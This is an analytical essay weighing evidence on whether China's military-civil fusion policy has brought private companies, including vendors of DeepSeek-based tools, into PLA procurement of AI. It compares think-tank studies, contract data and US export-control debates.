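CSET researchers sound more confident in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article based on the same research. It states that "the PLA is delivering", but its first example is a drone swarm that the PLA is still developing. It also says that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and the electromagnetic signatures of radars, and has little combat experience from which to collect it.

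## Does military-civil fusion work, and why do analysts disagree?

Few analysts now dispute that many private companies sell AI to the PLA, or that state-owned firms still get the largest contracts. They disagree about whether that makes military-civil fusion a success. Some count the companies that take part, some look at where the money goes, and others ask whether the PLA has better weapons as a result. Analysts also disagree about whether fusion policy brought the private companies in at all.

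### The skeptical case of 2021

In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai challenged American officials who spoke of fusion as something China had already achieved. As vice president, Mike Pence had said that "law and presidential fiat" forced companies in China to share technology with the military. Kania and Laskai found no law that did this. They granted that the party-state could make a company hand over an invention, but they doubted that coercion could build an arms industry, because a complex weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers. Companies also comply reluctantly. When a regulator demanded user data, the ride-hailing company Didi supplied it on paper.

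Kania and Laskai called fusion "primarily aspirational". State-owned conglomerates protected their monopolies, and Xi had done little to reform them. Private companies could often earn more from civilian customers. Those that wanted military work had to meet secrecy rules and obtain licenses, which could cost up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and take years. Companies with foreign investors could not get the licenses.

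The complaint about licenses is the part of the argument most relevant to SASTIND. But Kania and Laskai also point out that only some companies doing military work need the license the agency supervises.

Kania and Laskai also warned against comparing the announced funding for fusion with the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. More than 35 fusion investment funds had announced a combined total of over $68.5 billion since 2015, while the unit's 2019 budget was $44 million. But Chinese officials often announce what they hope to raise, not what they have. Some funds don't spend all they raise, and others may pass it back to the state-owned arms makers. The announced total is also uncertain. In 2023 Kania put the funding at tens of billions of yuan, or several billion dollars, between about 2016 and 2020.

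Kania and Laskai read Xi's personal attention to fusion as a sign of weakness, because he would have had less reason to push it if earlier reforms had worked. That is a sensible explanation of why the campaign began, but it isn't evidence of how it turned out.

Emily Weinstein warned against the opposite mistake that year in a *Foreign Policy* article, *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*. In an article for Defense One (2021), Kania and Laskai had themselves called the concerns about fusion "legitimate" because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. In the CNAS report, they also accepted that China's ability to direct money and industry might give it a long-term advantage.

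Kania sounded more worried by April 2023. In testimony to Congress's China commission, she still described fusion as uneven and incomplete, with more progress in new industries than in traditional ones, but she judged that its scope and scale were "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". This judgment can fit with her doubts in 2021, which were mostly about results, because a program can grow very large without producing good ones.

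That July, Kania explained her reasoning in an interview with The China Project, *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program*. She thought China's long-term advantage might come from the program's reach, with fusion offices in every province and down to the local level. Such a system could help direct civilian industry to military production in a war over Taiwan, but it could also be unwieldy. She also connected fusion to the Chinese balloon that caused a crisis with the United States in 2023. An entrepreneurial scientist at the company Eagles Men had developed similar airships, and Kania suggested that the central government may not have had full oversight of such work.

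### How many companies take part?

Kania and Laskai cited an estimate by Chinese experts that only 2 percent of China's private high-tech companies did defense work in 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles. The estimate for 2010 was less than 1 percent. They called the increase marginal progress, although the share had more than doubled.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* took a different view the same year, arguing that the many private suppliers in its data contradicted the usual picture of a bloated state industry.

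The two findings are compatible because one is a share of China's private high-tech companies and the other is a share of the PLA's AI suppliers. If China had 100,000 private high-tech companies, 2 percent would be 2,000, enough to outnumber the state-owned firms among those suppliers. The 2 percent estimate is the better answer to American officials who suspect every Chinese company, but CSET's figure better shows whom the PLA buys from.

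The most specific evidence about private companies since then concerns DeepSeek's models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Sunny Cheung (not Tai Ming Cheung) and Lau (2025) examined six months of notices on a PLA procurement platform. They found dozens of documents in which buyers explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models, and private companies had won most of the contracts. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these contracts are a tiny part of what the PLA buys.

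One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company eligible for classified work and based in a coal-mining region. Cheung and Lau infer that traditional suppliers could not meet the PLA's demand, though there are other possible explanations, such as a lower price. They also say that all of the company's large defense contracts are for AI hardware, which it builds mainly on Huawei processors. These contracts show that a private company can win valuable orders for computing equipment, but not that it develops military AI.

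Policy analyst Charles Sun goes further in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (*The Diplomat*, 2026). Sun combines the Jamestown analysis with CSET's 2025 study and concludes that private firms, not the state's defense industry, "are doing most of the delivering". This follows only if every supplier counts equally, whatever its contracts are worth, because state-owned firms received most of the known contract value among the repeat winners in CSET's data.

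Sun also overstates the Jamestown evidence, citing hundreds of DeepSeek-specific tenders where Cheung and Lau report dozens. The larger number may come from a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) that Cheung had analyzed several hundred PLA tenders in total. Reuters could not verify all of them.

### Did the policy bring them in?

McFaul and colleagues found wide participation by private companies and civilian universities in 2023 and 2024, and thought this might mean China had succeeded to some degree in creating competition. But they said it was unclear whether fusion policy was responsible.

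The policy may have helped, since the PLA opened a public procurement website in 2015 and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. But two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors in the CSET study were founded after 2010, when China's commercial AI industry was growing quickly anyway. To get speech recognition or small drones, the PLA would probably have had to deal with private companies even without a fusion strategy.

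Cheung and Lau suggest that private companies won the DeepSeek work because they adapt to new technology faster than state-owned ones. Sun agrees, arguing that because DeepSeek's models are freely available, companies compete on how quickly they can install and customize them, which favors small firms. Sun also points to US export controls, which made Nvidia chips hard to get. Companies turned to Huawei's chips and came to depend more on the Chinese government for computing power, so they use military contracts to show loyalty.

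If Sun is right, DeepSeek and US export controls may explain as much of the private companies' success as fusion does. But Sun's main example is 100 Trust, which Sun discusses because it won. A proper test would also include companies that depended on Huawei chips and worked quickly but lost.

The policy has become harder to track. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), also in *The Diplomat*, argues that Beijing stopped using the term because it had become an irritant in relations with the United States. In *Back to the Future* (2025), Tai Ming Cheung calls National Strategic Integration, which now includes fusion, opaque and still in its infancy. Researchers therefore have less information for tracing a company's success to a particular policy than they did in 2017.

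### A complete weapon from outside the conglomerates

Selling the PLA a whole weapon is a harder test of fusion than selling it a server or a small piece of software. The best-known candidate for such a sale is the TB-001, a long-endurance drone made by Sichuan Tengden. The China Aerospace Studies Institute says it is "very rare" for the PLA to acquire a complete system from an ostensibly private company, and contrasts Tengden with suppliers that fall under SASTIND. Chinese companies and ministries have used drones from the same series to deliver goods, monitor forest fires and boost telephone signals. The PLA appears to have used the military version on several occasions.

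Tengden still has fairly close ties to the state, however. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Sichuan Tengden Technology* (2022), its founder, Nie Haitao, had been deputy director and deputy chief engineer of a Chengdu aircraft design institute belonging to AVIC, the state aircraft conglomerate. Nie directly owned only about 2 percent of the parent company, and a group of executives and board members owned around 30 percent. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi control the two largest stakes through their investments, according to WordDisk's *Sichuan Tengden*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

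Analysts can agree on these facts and still disagree about what they mean. Tengden is a success if fusion is meant to give the PLA an alternative to the conglomerates, and in that case the provincial money is part of how the policy works. But if the aim is to bring in ideas from the commercial economy, Tengden is a weaker example, because a conglomerate trained its founder. Under CSET's definition, Tengden could count as a nontraditional vendor despite its provincial shareholders.

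The TB-001 is also evidence about aircraft, not AI. A company can build a good drone that a person flies by remote control.

### Does the PLA fight better because of it?

Some analysts judge fusion by what the PLA can do. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, argue that it has worked because it has let the PLA field asymmetric capabilities, which exploit an opponent's weaknesses instead of matching its strengths. Jonathon Lee (2025), an Australian Army major, calls fusion "broadly successful" in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, which he wrote for the Marine Corps University Press while a student at a US Marine Corps school. He credits fusion with helping the PLA extend its ability to keep enemy forces away from China's coast, and with agreements that let the military use the networks of civilian delivery companies such as JD Logistics.

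These are real military benefits if fusion caused them, but they have little to do with AI. Delivery contracts don't require new technology, and the missiles that could keep American ships at a distance come largely from the conglomerates. Lee's source for the claim about keeping enemy forces away is a 2021 article, which can't reflect the AI contracts of 2023 and later.

Lee then lists obstacles that resemble those in the CNAS report, including protected monopolies, weak incentives for private companies and a shortage of advanced chips. His passage on incentives quotes Kania and Laskai, so his study doesn't independently confirm that incentives were still weak in 2025. Lee accepts nearly all of their criticisms but still calls fusion a success, because he gives more weight to the PLA's overall modernization than to the reform of the arms industry.

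The evidence on DeepSeek is closer to the actual use of AI, and it is mixed. Cheung and Lau report that a senior designer at AVIC's institute in Shenyang said his team was already using DeepSeek for aircraft research. But experts at a PLA artillery academy found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes produced dangerous tactical suggestions, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Defense research institutes also complained about unstable response times and tests too small to trust.

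Sun cites a more favorable result from Xi'an Technological University, where a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. The comparison covers only speed, so it doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

### Corruption as evidence

Analysts have used corruption to explain both why private companies were kept out and why they are getting in. Kania and Laskai wrote that graft and familiarity appeared to have encouraged top officers to keep buying from the conglomerates, even when better private alternatives may have existed. They also cited reports of "turmoil and greed" in some fusion funds.

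Sun thinks Xi's purge of the military may have weakened this advantage. A CSIS database records the removal of more than 100 senior officers, many in connection with procurement corruption. In Sun's view, the purge broke up the relationships that established suppliers relied on and so helped companies that could compete on speed. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing with evidence that buyers changed suppliers after their superiors were removed.

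Private companies cheat too. In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted false materials in a bid. Sun treats this as a sign that the PLA wants more AI than competent companies can supply, which tempts firms to exaggerate their abilities. However, Sun does not say what was false. The company might have exaggerated its technology or forged a financial record. The ban is good evidence for Sun's broader point that winning contracts doesn't prove ability, but it is weak evidence about the quality of Chinese military AI.

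### Export controls and research ties

Kania and Laskai wanted a "highly targeted approach" to research ties and technology exports. They opposed proposals to block all Chinese students and criticized a May 2020 presidential order that restricted visas for students and researchers from institutions linked to fusion. They thought the order confused a plan to reform China's own industry with technology transfer in general, because it defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. They also hoped US policy could give Chinese companies with global ambitions a reason to avoid military work, but by July 2023 Kania thought that chance had largely passed.

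In *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Farrow, a US Air Force captain, draws the more aggressive conclusion that the United States should try to disrupt fusion because it lets Beijing turn investment in technology into military uses quickly and efficiently. If Kania and Laskai were right that monopolies and red tape kept fusion from working well, broad disruption would harm American research and business for a smaller military benefit than Farrow expects.

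McFaul and colleagues fall between these positions. They found that US sanctions did not cover the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data, which makes it harder to weaken the PLA by restricting its traditional suppliers. They want a system that blocks the PLA's access to advanced technology but lets harmless research collaborations continue. In Chin's *Wall Street Journal* article, McFaul said that the range of technologies in the data "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain" China's military modernization.

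Chip controls avoid part of this problem because they can restrict a product no matter which Chinese company wants it. McFaul and Bresnick favor limiting China's access to American computing power. They point out that the PLA is adopting commercial language models, many of which, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. Probasco and colleagues also conclude that American AI hardware helps the PLA modernize. They add that the PLA's fast prototyping should encourage the United States to reform how it buys weapons.

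Sun agrees that lists of restricted companies work poorly against small firms, whose owners can close one company and reopen under another name. But Sun thinks supporters of chip controls underrate a drawback. The controls slow China's access to computing power but also push companies toward Huawei chips and military customers. Both effects could be real, and Sun does not estimate which is larger. Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but it could not confirm Sunny Cheung's claim of a shift toward them. It also noted that such a shift would coincide with Beijing's own campaign for Chinese technology, so US controls may not be the only cause.
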